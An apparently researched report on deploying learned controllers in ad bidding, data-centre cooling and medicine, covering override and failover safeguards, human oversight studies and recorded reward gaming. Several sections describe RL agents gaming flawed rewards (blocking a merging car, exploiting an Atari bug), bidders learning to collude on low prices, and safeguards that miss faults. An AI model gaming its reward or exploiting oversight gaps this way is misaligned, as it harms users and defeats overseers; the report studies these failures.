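Two live tests, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion impressions, compared the new parameters with the old ones. The first, before launch, found a gain of 0.17% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.30%). The second, after launch, put some traffic back on the old parameters and found a gain of 0.16% (0.03% to 0.27%). These gains are about a third of the simulated gain but still worthwhile at Meta's scale. If the noisy bidder had run on 5% of traffic, a 0.17% gain on all traffic would have made up for the loss from exploration in about two days.

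Korenkevych and colleagues warn that even a slightly poor policy can lose a company millions of dollars within hours at this scale, so they did not let an undertrained policy bid on live traffic. Their results are unusually precise, but the performance metric is a proxy for the value of the impressions, so a tight interval around 0.17% doesn't show whether advertisers' sales rose by the same amount.

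### Predicted and credited sales

*A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built for Alibaba in which the reward for winning an impression is its predicted value. Suppose the prediction model gives a group of users a 3% chance of buying when the true chance is 1%. The bidder wins more impressions from these users, and its reward rises. In a cooling plant, the energy meter would soon reveal such an error, but the bidder's reward does not. Somebody has to compare the predictions with actual sales and retrain the prediction model.

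Predictions can still be better than measurements that arrive late. Some conversions happen long after the ad appears, so a bidder that counts only the sales recorded so far underestimates its success. *LDACP* (2024) describes a five-day test at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, in which bidders used predicted totals instead of the running count. Conversions rose by 8.68%, and compliance with cost targets improved by 2.29%.

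Even a complete count of sales doesn't show which ones the ads caused. The usual rule, last-touch attribution, gives all the credit to whichever bidding service showed the buyer the last ad. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two users. User A has a 4% chance of buying after seeing an ad and a 3% chance without it. User B has a 2% chance with the ad and a 0.1% chance without it. If the bidder can show the ad to only one of them, choosing A leads to 0.041 expected purchases from the pair, and choosing B leads to 0.05. But the expected credit is 0.04 for A and 0.02 for B. A learner rewarded for credited purchases would choose A and sell less, which is gaming if the advertiser's goal is more sales.

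Xu and colleagues tested this on Yahoo's bidding service. They divided users at random into three equal groups. One saw no ads from the service, one saw ads from a bidder that based its bids on the chance of buying, and one saw ads from a bidder that based its bids on how much an ad would raise that chance. Both bidders spent the same budget for each advertiser and received the same credit. The table shows how many more actions, such as purchases, each bidder's group took than the group without ads.

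| Advertiser | Actions credited to each bidder | Extra actions, usual bidder | Extra actions, increase-based bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 | 184 |
| 2 | 80 | 73 | 157 |
| 3 | 240 | 39 | 71 |
| 4 | 200 | 124 | 579 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,098 | 2,681 |

Advertiser 3 paid the usual bidder for 240 actions and got about 39 extra ones. Allowing for chance, the true number of extra actions was probably below 150. Yahoo made less money with the better bidder, because it paid 1% to 38% more for the impressions and earned the same amount from advertisers. Neither bidder used RL, so this is field evidence that the reward is easy to exploit, but not that a learner has exploited it.

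Experiments that withhold ads from some users can measure the extra sales directly. But *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) notes that these experiments are expensive, slow and statistically noisy, and recommends using them to calibrate the everyday figures that credit sales to ads. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that Meta introduced a product for attributing incremental conversions worldwide in June 2025. Meta's own testing showed an average rise of 46% in such conversions, though that number is hard to interpret without the baseline.

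### Alibaba's thousand competing advertisers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2018) describes bidders trained for ads in Alibaba's shopping search. Every hour, a bidder chose one of 100 multipliers to apply to the predicted chance of a purchase. Its reward was the value of the purchases made in that hour.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose a coarse time step of one hour. A version that learned from individual auctions improved purchases per unit cost by 250% on the simulated day it trained on, but did 10% worse than Alibaba's existing bidder on another day. The hourly version gained 120% on the first day and 99% on the second. Its gains carried over because hourly totals follow similar patterns from day to day. Zhao and colleagues trained the system in a simulator built from auction logs, using data collected the day before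 the live test, although Rawat describes it as learning online.

They then ran the following tests against the existing bidder.

| Test | Reward | Improvement in purchases per unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, ten ads | Own purchases | 98.7% |
| Live, the same ten ads | Own purchases | 35.0% |
| Live, 1,000 competing ads | Own purchases | 6.3% |
| Live, 1,000 competing ads | Own purchases plus everyone's | 13.0% |

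The ten ads shared no keywords, so their bidders didn't compete with one another. Results for individual ads ranged from a 10% loss to a 65% gain.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that competition could explain the fall from 35% to 6%, which is plausible. Suppose evening impressions cost 50 cents and bring in 80 cents. If one bidder learns this, it can buy more of them at about the same price. If a thousand do, they bid the price up towards 80 cents and most of the profit disappears. But the thousand ads may also have had less room for improvement than the ten. A cleaner test would run the same ten ads alone and then among the thousand. The rise from 6% to 13% is better evidence that interactions matter, because both bidders ran on the same thousand ads, although they report no confidence intervals for it.

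Testing a controller in isolation or against replayed bid logs therefore shows only how it performs when other bidders behave as before. A platform also needs to know how it performs when they adapt. Wen and colleagues trained bidders assuming their rivals' bids were fixed, then let them all bid together in a simulation. The advertisers won impressions with a total value of 101.0, compared with 104.1 when the bidders had trained together, and the platform earned 68.3 instead of 86.8.

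A live randomized test can also mislead if the old and new bidders compete in the same auctions. The new bidder might do better partly by taking impressions from the old one, and that advantage would vanish once everyone used the new bidder. One remedy is to run two separate markets, each with its own bidders and users.

### When bidders learn to bid low

Bidders that share a reward can also learn to keep prices down. Wen and colleagues showed this with two simulated bidders in a second-price auction. When each learned from its own winnings, the platform's revenue was 69, 85 and 71 under three splits of the same total budget. When both learned from their combined winnings, revenue fell to 28, 26 and 30. The loser's bid sets the price, so a low losing bid saves the winner's budget for later auctions. The total value of the impressions won rose to 64, from between 56 and 58, because the bidder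 with more money no longer outbid the one that valued an impression more.

Bidders that pursue only their own rewards might also learn to keep bids low. The theoretical evidence comes mostly from simple games. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes a proof that Q-learners which remember one previous round converge on cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without being programmed to. The proof shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is common in advertising markets, which have far more participants, as well as budgets and changing demand.

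Simulations suggest that the auction's rules affect whether learning bidders settle on low bids. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) describes earlier work in which they did so in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bid, if they received no extra feedback. They didn't do so in second-price auctions. Wen and colleagues got low bids in a second-price auction by giving both bidders the same reward, so a second-price rule does little to prevent low bids if the designer rewards cooperation.

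Field evidence is much weaker. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* notes that existing data can't show which features of the algorithms or markets produce the outcomes. In Alibaba's live test, the shared reward doesn't seem to have worked mainly by lowering prices. Cost per click was only 0.7% below the existing bidder's with the shared reward, but 3.4% below it when each bidder learned from its own purchases.

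*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds empirical evidence that product prices might be lower when algorithms set both prices and bids. One possible reason is that lower advertising prices let sellers charge less for their products.

### Whose goal the reward serves

Low bids save advertisers money but reduce the platform's revenue, so whether to prevent them depends on whose goal the bidder is meant to serve. Korenkevych and colleagues point out that the platform owns the bidder, but the advertiser pays for the bids. The platform also runs the auction and receives the payment.

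To protect the platform's revenue, Wen and colleagues trained a second learner alongside each bidder to set a minimum bid. If the bidder goes below the minimum, neither learner receives a reward. If the bidder meets it, the second learner earns the price paid in the auction, so it learns to raise the minimum as far as the bidder will follow. The second learners operate only during training, so the live auction needs no new rule. In a five-day test on 1% of the traffic in Alibaba's Taobao display advertising, the full system increased the value won by advertisers by 4.6% and reduced the platform's revenue by 3.9%, compared with bidders that learned only from their own rewards. The safeguard didn't preserve all the revenue, although the drop could reflect a different allocation of impressions as well as lower bids. *Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial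 Sponsored Search* (2021), which describes another Taobao system, adds an explicit constraint on platform revenue for the same reason.

More recently, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argued in *PlatformBid* that a bidder on a large platform should maximize both advertisers' conversions and the platform's revenue. Their simulated market has a minimum price, set at 80% of the lowest winning price in the original data, because learners tended to lower their bids together when rewards were rare. Their score still penalizes overspending, which they say erodes advertisers' trust and the platform's long-term health. A bidder that wins 100 conversions at 20% above the advertiser's target cost scores only 69.

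The user's interests enter mainly through the auction rules. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that platforms subsidize bids for ads they predict a user will find relevant. Alibaba's search auction similarly multiplied each bid by a score for relevance and personalization. This should reduce irrelevant ads, but relevance, like the reward, is a prediction. None of the rewards described here measures whether buyers were satisfied with their purchases.

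### Bidders built on generative models

Several platforms now use models that generate bids much as language models generate text. A Decision Transformer reads a campaign's recent states and bids, along with a target total reward, and produces the next bidding parameter. A diffusion model gradually turns random noise into a plausible future for the whole campaign, and another program works out the bids from that future. Both kinds of model learn from logs without having to estimate Q, though many designers add a Q estimate so that the model can improve on past bidding instead of just imitating it.

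Kuaishou's existing bidder was a Decision Transformer. *Generative Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Competitive Auctions via Diffusion Completer-Aligner* (2025) reports that a diffusion model raised conversions by 2.0% over it at similar spending, in a seven-day test covering about 14,700 campaigns a day. Yang and colleagues later tested BidFlow, which learns to imitate logged bids and then shifts towards bids with higher estimated Q. It uses a related generative method but is faster because it produces each bid in a single step. In a 13-day test that gave each bidder a third of the traffic, BidFlow increased conversions, weighted by advertisers' target costs, by 0.68% and spending by 0.30%. Kuaishou has since deployed it fully for live-stream advertising.

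BidFlow's lead was much larger in simulation. When all 48 simulated advertisers used the same method, BidFlow won 11% more conversions than a Decision Transformer designed to account for cost targets. But when half the advertisers used a basic Decision Transformer and the other half used the method under test, BidFlow's overall score was lower than the cost-aware Decision Transformer's. Yang and colleagues compare their live test to this mixed market, but they ran the test in two isolated environments. If those environments were fully isolated, the live test was closer to the simulation in which all advertisers used the same method.

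Alibaba has combined a generative planner with RL that scores and improves its plans. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) reports 3% more sales by value than an earlier generative bidder, and 5% more for campaigns with a target return. Spending also matters, and it changed by less than 2% in the main live comparison.

Other companies have replaced, or are trying to replace, quite different incumbents:

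- JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, had used a model that imitates past bidding because it was stable and predictable. *SEGB* (2026) describes a test of a generative replacement on 20% of budget and traffic. The slowest 1% of its responses took at least about 37 milliseconds, compared with 15 for the old model, but the platform allows 100.
- The e-commerce platform in *PRO-Bid* (2026) already used a highly tuned RL bidder. It compared a generative one with it for seven days, giving each 10% of traffic.
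- *AHBid* (2026) uses a diffusion model to plan a campaign across several advertising channels and a conventional controller to adjust the bids. Its live test lasted two weeks in August 2025.
- The incumbent in *HOBA* (2026) combined a Decision Transformer with hand-written tuning rules. The trial of its replacement began with 1,247 campaigns, 5% of the platform's ads, and reached 4,982 in December 2025.

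These platforms accept more complex live models than Meta did, but they still limit the new bidder's initial exposure and keep the old one running for comparison. Most tests lasted one or two weeks, long enough to count billions of impressions. But that gives advertisers little time to change their budgets or targets in response, and rival platforms little time to retrain their bidders.

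## Overrides, failover and the return of control

An advertising platform keeps its old bidder running mainly for comparison, but a plant also needs its old controller to take over when the learned one fails. The plant needs several separate mechanisms to decide when to switch to the old controller and when to return control to the learned one.

### Five safeguards

The word "override" can refer to any of five safeguards, each with its own trigger.

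| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local check on each command | A command outside the plant's own limits | A garbled message or a bug in the learner's software | A permitted command that is wrong for the conditions |
| Operator's veto | A person's judgement | A problem that nobody wrote a rule for | Anything the operator doesn't notice or can't judge |
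| Automatic failover | A measured violation | Trouble that the learner failed to predict | Trouble that no sensor measures |
| Hand-back | No command passes the learner's own constraints | Conflicting constraints, or conditions too hard to handle within them | A bad command that passes because a prediction is wrong |
| Manual switch to resume | An earlier cut-out | A fault that would recur if the learner came straight back | A fault that nobody investigates before flipping the switch |

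A single fault can get past most of these safeguards. Suppose the thermometer in a chiller plant's common pipe sticks at 43 °F while the water warms to 48 °F, above a limit of 45 °F. The local check accepts every setpoint because each is within its permitted range. The learner's input shows cool water, so it finds plenty of permitted commands and never hands back control. Automatic failover relies on the same thermometer, so it detects no violation. Only the operator might catch the fault, through a suspiciously flat line on a graph or a complaint from the building. Giving the failover its own thermometer would be a cheap improvement.

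A local check can also do more than enforce fixed limits. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) argues that data centres need to evaluate an AI's commands in real time before acting on them, and uses digital twins to make deployment more reliable. A twin could reject a setpoint that is within limits but too warm for a hot afternoon. It would still make errors wherever its model of the building was inaccurate, and a stuck thermometer would also give it false readings.

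### Google's eight mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms for the system that controlled cooling in Google's data centres in 2018:

- estimates of uncertainty, which remove low-confidence actions from consideration
- two-layer verification of each command
- continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints
- automatic failover to a "neutral state" after a violation
- smooth transfer during a failover, to prevent sudden changes
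- constant communication between the cloud software and the plant
- the on-site rules, as a backup
- human override, which is always available and takes priority over the AI

In two-layer verification, the cloud software checks a command against a list of constraints that the operators defined, and the plant's local control system then checks it against its own list. A bug in the cloud therefore can't push the plant past its local limits. The second layer is less useful when a limit is missing from both lists. If the same people wrote both and never thought of that limit, a command that exceeds it will pass both checks.

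The uncertainty check needs a cut-off, and Gamble and Gao don't explain how they chose theirs. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes one method, for a learned controller of a power network. It identifies critical states in held-out data by how much worse the learned policy does than a reference policy in the long run. If there are 200 critical states and the designers accept missing 5%, they set the cut-off at a level of uncertainty that 190 of them reach. A conventional optimizer takes over whenever the live policy's uncertainty reaches that level. The 95% coverage applies only to the held-out states, so a new kind of fault about which the policy is confidently wrong would not trigger the switch. The method also doesn't limit how many harmless states trigger it.

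Changing setpoints suddenly during a failover can upset equipment, but changing them slowly prolongs the problem that caused the failover. If the learner has raised the chilled water setpoint to 52 °F and the transfer lowers it by 1 °F every five minutes, the setpoint takes 35 minutes to reach 45 °F.

Gamble and Gao don't define the neutral state either. It could mean stopping for a slow vehicle, but a data centre overheats if its cooling stops, so there the neutral state presumably keeps the equipment running at a cautious setting. Whether that setting is safe depends on the plant's condition at the time.

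### BCOOLER's switch

In Luo and colleagues' deployment, the old rules controlled the plants by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator of the building management system switched on AI control.

BCOOLER switched off automatically if it violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if a software bug or conflicting constraints kept it from producing any action. Without the tolerance, BCOOLER would have lost control whenever it broke one of the overly tight limits that the old rules broke too. The DeepMind team and Trane, which provided the building management system, could also switch it off by hand if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. Trane then had to switch BCOOLER back on. Luo and colleagues mention this step right after the manual shutdowns, so it may not have applied to every automatic shutdown.

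BCOOLER hands control back to the old rules when it has no actions left to choose from. Rawat describes this as having no safe action, which is slightly inaccurate because conflicting constraints can rule out every action even when the plant is running normally. BCOOLER can also run out of actions on an afternoon so hot that every candidate is likely to break the temperature limit. In that case, the old rules may break the limit too.

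A switch that only a person can reset can also help reveal faults. Luo and colleagues discovered some faults in their live sensor data only by monitoring BCOOLER closely or by noticing that the plant had "kicked out" the controller. If BCOOLER had resumed by itself five minutes later, those faults might have gone unnoticed for longer. However, the plant loses savings while it waits for someone to act, and the wait could last a whole weekend. Gamble and Gao explain how Google's operators could leave AI control but not what had to happen before it resumed.

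### The state that the fallback inherits

An incumbent controller may have run safely for years, but only in conditions produced by its own control. When a learned controller hands back control, the plant may be in a state in which the incumbent has never operated.

Storage is a clear example of the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a building needs 800 tons of cooling for four hours every evening and its chillers can supply only 600. The old rules store 800 ton-hours in a tank during the day, enough to supply the other 200 tons. A learned controller uses some of the stored water profitably in the afternoon, then fails at 5 p.m. with 300 ton-hours left. The old rules take over, and the tank is empty by 6:30. The building gets too warm, even though no limit was broken before the failover and the old rules work as they always have.

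Control engineers have a standard design for this problem, called the Simplex architecture. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler baseline controller that somebody has, and a decision module that switches between them. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, explain it with a ground rover whose baseline controller just brakes as hard as possible. The distance it needs to stop is

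braking distance = speed² / (2 × maximum deceleration)

At 10 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the rover needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 9 metres from a wall ahead, the baseline controller can no longer prevent a collision. The states from which the baseline controller can keep the rover safe form its recoverable region. The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller before the rover leaves that region. If it checks every half second and the rover keeps moving at 10 metres per second between checks, it has to switch while the wall is still at least 15 metres away.

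*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes recoverable states from admissible ones, which satisfy all the limits at present. When a violation triggers failover, the plant is already outside the admissible states. That is often good enough for water temperature, which the old rules can bring back down, but it would be useless for the rover. In the storage example, the designers could require the learner to keep 800 ton-hours in the tank at 5 p.m., which would make recoverability an ordinary constraint.

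*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the baseline controller doesn't have to perform as well as the learner. It could waste energy, provided it keeps the plant safe. But a weak baseline restricts the learner, which has to keep the plant in states the baseline can recover from. If the fallback needed only 300 ton-hours at 5 p.m., the learner could use the rest of the tank to save money. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by preparing several fallback controllers for a mobile robot and switching among them according to the conditions. Their design kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

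Proving a fallback safe is the difficult part, and the sources on BCOOLER and Google's data centres mention no such proof for the old rules. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace a proof in advance. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. The same approach could be applied to a building's old rules, but the checks would need a reliable model of how the building responds.

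### Giving control back to the learner

In the traditional Simplex design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently after a switch. This is safe but gives up all the learner's benefits after one mistake. If the learner instead regains control as soon as the violation ends, the plant can cycle all day, with the learner warming the water past the limit and the baseline controller cooling it again.

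Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control to the learner automatically. The decision module can simulate the learner and the plant for a number of steps, and return control only if no new switch would occur in that time. Or it can wait until the plant is a set distance inside the boundary that triggers a switch. A badly chosen condition would cause more switching but wouldn't make the system unsafe, because the check on each command continues after the learner regains control.

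They also retrain the learner in shadow mode while the baseline controller runs the system. A simulator calculates what each of the learner's proposed actions would have done, and unsafe proposals receive a large penalty.

An experiment with a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole the controller must keep balanced, suggests that this penalty matters. In one version of the training, the baseline controller replaced each unsafe action and the learner trained on the replacement. In the other, the learner trained on its own unsafe action, with the penalty attached. After a million steps, the policies trained on replacements proposed an unsafe action in all 1,000 test runs, while the policies trained with penalties did so in none.

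The pendulum result suggests a risk with safeguards that silently correct a learner's commands, as the building management system could do with BCOOLER's, although a pendulum is far simpler than a chiller plant. If the training data include only the corrected command, they don't show that the learner's own proposal was bad, and the learner may keep relying on the correction.

### When the operator can't judge the advice

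Human override assumes that a person can recognize a bad command. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), a short summary of another outlet's report, describes a case where this was difficult. During a tornado watch, the AI at one of Google's data centres in the American Midwest changed the cooling plant's settings in a way that operators found counterintuitive. After looking more closely, they decided the settings were right for saving energy in those conditions. Operators at the butadiene plant in Yokkaichi were similarly puzzled when they phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI.

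The AI seems to have been right in both cases, but an operator who learns from such cases that its strange settings usually turn out well has less reason to intervene when one is a mistake.

The best evidence on this question comes from medicine. The AI Clinician, an RL system for sepsis, had no hard-coded rules to stop it from recommending obviously dangerous doses, as the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) explains. At the bedside, the doctor would have been the main safeguard. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, *PLOS Digital Health*, 2025) tested how well 38 intensive care doctors did this job in a simulated ward.

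Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a chart, a monitor showing vital signs and a nurse played by one of the researchers. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw the AI's recommendation, and chose again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had invented all six recommendations. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure.

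The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations because it also counts requests for a senior opinion, but it compares this with the 29%, which excludes those requests. Doctors asked for a senior opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, so the comparable figure for safe ones is at least 36%. Counting the requests as stops also assumes that the senior doctor would reject the recommendation, but senior doctors in the study stopped only 83% of unsafe recommendations, about the same as the 79% for juniors.

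In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it, and none switched the other way. With so few doctors, the true share who would switch could be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%.

These results probably overstate how well human override works. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made doctors more likely to stop them. The doctors were under no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the system on current patients. They also looked at every recommendation, whereas a plant operator supervising a controller that acts every five minutes would have to review 288 sets of commands a day.

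False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than in the experiment, where a third of the advice was unsafe. Suppose a real system gave unsafe advice once in 100 recommendations, and doctors stopped safe and unsafe advice at the same rates as in the experiment. Out of 10,000 recommendations, they would stop 83 unsafe ones and about 2,870 safe ones, and let 17 unsafe ones through. Fewer than 3% of their interventions would involve unsafe advice. Some of the other interventions might still be reasonable, since doctors disagree about the right doses, but it would be hard to tell from the record which interventions had protected a patient.

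The study gives little support for explanations as a remedy. Every recommendation came with four kinds, including the predicted effect on mortality and the data that had most influenced the advice. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that they looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but nearly all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. The sample was too small to rule out a modest increase in attention to the explanations. The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of each kind didn't match how much they looked at it. They also didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient significantly more often after unsafe advice.

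In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, researcher Dane Morey argues that people and AI together must be able to cope with an algorithm that performs badly. Existing rules don't test for this, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. The European Union's AI Act and the risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute, both call for human oversight, but neither examines how an AI's advice changes the overseer's decisions. In the simulated ward, doctors changed their chosen dose in 46% of cases after seeing the advice.

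### How often people intervene

Operators of learned controllers publish very little about how often people or backup systems take over. Gamble and Gao do not report how many overrides or failovers occurred, and Luo and colleagues do not report the number of cut-outs. Zhan and colleagues report no violations in 2,000 hours of controlling a data centre's cooling, but a count of violations leaves out any occasion when a person stepped in before a limit was broken. The owner of the Yokkaichi plant is an exception, and reports that nobody took over manually in 840 hours.

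Medicine has a few more figures on how often people accept automated advice, though none for RL at the bedside. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, describes a randomized trial of a program that adapted mealtime insulin doses to each patient by comparing new situations with past ones. The 33 patients in the analysis accepted 78.7% of its recommendations, compared with 93.5% from a standard calculator. They rejected the adaptive advice about three times as often, although it was safe and controlled their glucose about as well. Wang and colleagues built an RL system to choose insulin doses, and the nearest equivalent figure for it is that 81% of its doses on past cases were close to those of an expert panel. Doctors at the bedside might accept a larger or smaller share.

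The number of overrides alone would be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that the controller is good, that its limits are loose or that nobody is watching. If the controller often hands back control, the cause could be a single pair of conflicting constraints. Each time the controller cuts out, a useful log would record the cause, the condition of the plant and how long the controller stays off.

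The length of a cut-out also affects the savings. If a learner saves 13% while it runs the plant but is off for a tenth of the time, the owner saves about 11.7% overall. Luo and colleagues don't explain how they counted the hours after a cut-out on days assigned to BCOOLER. If cut-outs tended to happen in difficult conditions, leaving those hours out would make the controller look better than it was.

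## What gaming and unsafe behaviour has been recorded

The field studies described so far report no injuries or damaged equipment, but they do describe cold rooms, temperatures outside set limits and controllers that cut out. A few also contain possible gaming, in which the reward rises in a way that doesn't serve the goal. The table lists the cases with the best evidence first. It leaves out the dispute over whether a sepsis policy gamed its evaluation, because that policy was never used to treat patients.

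| Field case | What happened | Was it gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| RL heating in an Indiana house | The occupants twice complained when the house was at the temperature they had asked for | Probably, in a mild form |
| BCOOLER's 47 °F setpoint | The controller raised a chiller's setpoint because two thermometers disagreed | It depends which thermometer was wrong |
| Control of one room in a larger building | The room's meter recorded savings, but neighbouring rooms may have supplied some of the heat | Possibly, but the trials didn't correct for this heat |
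| Yahoo's advertising bidder | It earned credit for some purchases that people would have made without the ads | The reward had this flaw, but the bidder didn't use RL |

The Indiana occupants' first complaint looks like an ordinary error, because further training corrected the controller's low weight on comfort. The two later complaints probably arose because the reward counted no discomfort at the requested 18 °C, so the controller improved its score by cooling the house to that temperature even though the occupants felt cold. More training on the same reward would not have fixed this. The harm was small, and two complaints are weak evidence.

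A reward based on one room's meter is easy to game because it gives the learner credit for heat that comes through the walls from neighbouring rooms. Khabbazi and Kircher give the example of a square room with two outside walls, insulated twice as well as the inside ones. If prices change slowly, the true saving is a third of the apparent one. Researchers noticed the problem in the early 1990s, and some early teams designed their experiments to account for it, but many later trials ignored it. Nobody knows whether an RL controller has exploited it.

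### The 47 °F setpoint

Luo and colleagues reported that one chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the common pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER therefore raised that chiller's setpoint from 45 to 47 °F. The table shows how the true water temperature depends on which thermometer was wrong.

| Fault | True temperature at a 45 °F setpoint | True temperature at a 47 °F setpoint | Effect of the change |
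|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller thermometer reads 2 °F high | 43 °F | 45 °F | Saves energy within the limit |
| Pipe thermometer reads 2 °F low | 45 °F | 47 °F | Breaks the limit by 2 °F |
| Chiller reads 1 °F high, pipe 1 °F low | 44 °F | 46 °F | Breaks the limit by 1 °F |

The temperature readings are the same in every row. The reward doesn't distinguish the three cases either, because it counts only electricity, and warmer water saves electricity in all of them. If a chiller's efficiency rises by about 3% per kelvin, as in the simulated plants described earlier, raising the setpoint by 2 °F cuts its electricity use by roughly 3% whichever thermometer is wrong. The chiller's total electricity use might not reveal the true temperature, because a difference of 3% could be hidden by dirt and mineral deposits, which Luo and colleagues note also change a chiller's efficiency over time.

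BCOOLER's safety filter doesn't help either, because it relies on the pipe thermometer, so 47 °F passes in every row. Any violation count based on the same thermometer would also miss the problem. If the thermometer read low, the record would show that the controller saved energy and stayed within its limit.

Luo and colleagues plotted single-chiller readings to check for drift, and those readings could have narrowed down the fault. If each chiller in turn read 2 °F above the pipe, the pipe thermometer was probably at fault, whereas if only one did, the fault was probably in that chiller's thermometer. The sensors are in slightly different places, so even accurate ones could disagree a little. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because chilled water usually warms slightly as it flows through a pipe, which would make the pipe reading higher than the chiller's.

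A thermometer that drifts slowly would be harder to catch. If the pipe reading fell by half a degree Fahrenheit each month while the true temperature stayed the same, BCOOLER, which retrained every day, would keep raising the setpoint, and its savings would appear to grow. Savings did grow during the trial that Luo and colleagues plot, but nothing in their account suggests that the pipe thermometer drifted, and an error of 2 °F couldn't explain most of a 9% or 13% saving. The possibility of drift is still a reason to check the thermometer used to enforce a limit before attributing growing savings to a controller's learning.

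### Flawed rewards in simulators

In a simulator, researchers can write down the intended goal as a second reward, hide it from the learner and track how it changes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this with nine flawed rewards across four simulators: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. Some rewards gave the right quantities the wrong weights, some used a different quantity, and one measured only part of the road. The table shows three of the nine.

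| Simulator | Intended goal | Flaw in the reward | What larger networks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short journeys and smooth driving | Average speed replaced journey time | To stop cars on a slip road so that they never joined the motorway |
| Epidemic | A balance of health, economic and political costs | It left out political cost | To impose restrictions before many people were visibly ill |
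| Insulin | Low total cost to the patient | Medical risk replaced cost | To give more insulin, which lowered the risk but cost more |

In the traffic example, blocking the slip road can raise the average speed, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all 21 slow to 50 mph. If it waits, the other 20 drive at 60 mph and the average is 57 mph, counting the stopped car as zero. A learner rewarded for average speed would therefore keep the car waiting. Over a five-mile trip, letting it join would delay the other drivers by a minute each, or 20 minutes in total. Once the blocked driver has been delayed by more than that, the policy has increased total journey time.

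This trick wasn't possible in the Tennessee motorway experiment, because the learned controller could not set the cruise control below 20 mph and each car had a person at the wheel.

The epidemic result is less clearly a failure. The larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, and scored badly only because the intended goal included the political cost of restricting people too early. The insulin example is also debatable, because Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient who can't easily afford treatment. At their prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, yet the larger networks used enough extra insulin to cost more overall. Later studies reversed this, making low cost the reward and the patient's health the goal. A policy that saves money by letting the patient's blood glucose become dangerous is a much clearer case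 of gaming.

### What happens when the learner gets stronger

Pan and colleagues also varied how well each learner could optimize. As networks grew by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, five of the nine rewards led to worse results on the intended goal. In four of those five, the decline was sudden. For example, a smaller network let the car join the motorway, while a larger one kept it waiting. Good behaviour from a weak controller is therefore limited evidence that a stronger one with the same reward will behave well.

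Network size wasn't the only factor. In the traffic simulator, letting cars choose their acceleration more precisely left the reward about the same but worsened performance on the intended goal. More testing for infection had a similar, smaller effect in the epidemic simulation. With one Atari reward, larger networks seemed to do no harm, but longer training lowered the intended score. Some agents in that game also exploited a bug that froze their plane at the start of a level, which let them survive without shooting.

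A reward can be gamed even when it usually tracks the goal. In most of the tests where gaming occurred, the reward and the goal were still positively correlated after training. Finding a correlation between low energy use and good operation in old plant records would therefore not rule out gaming.

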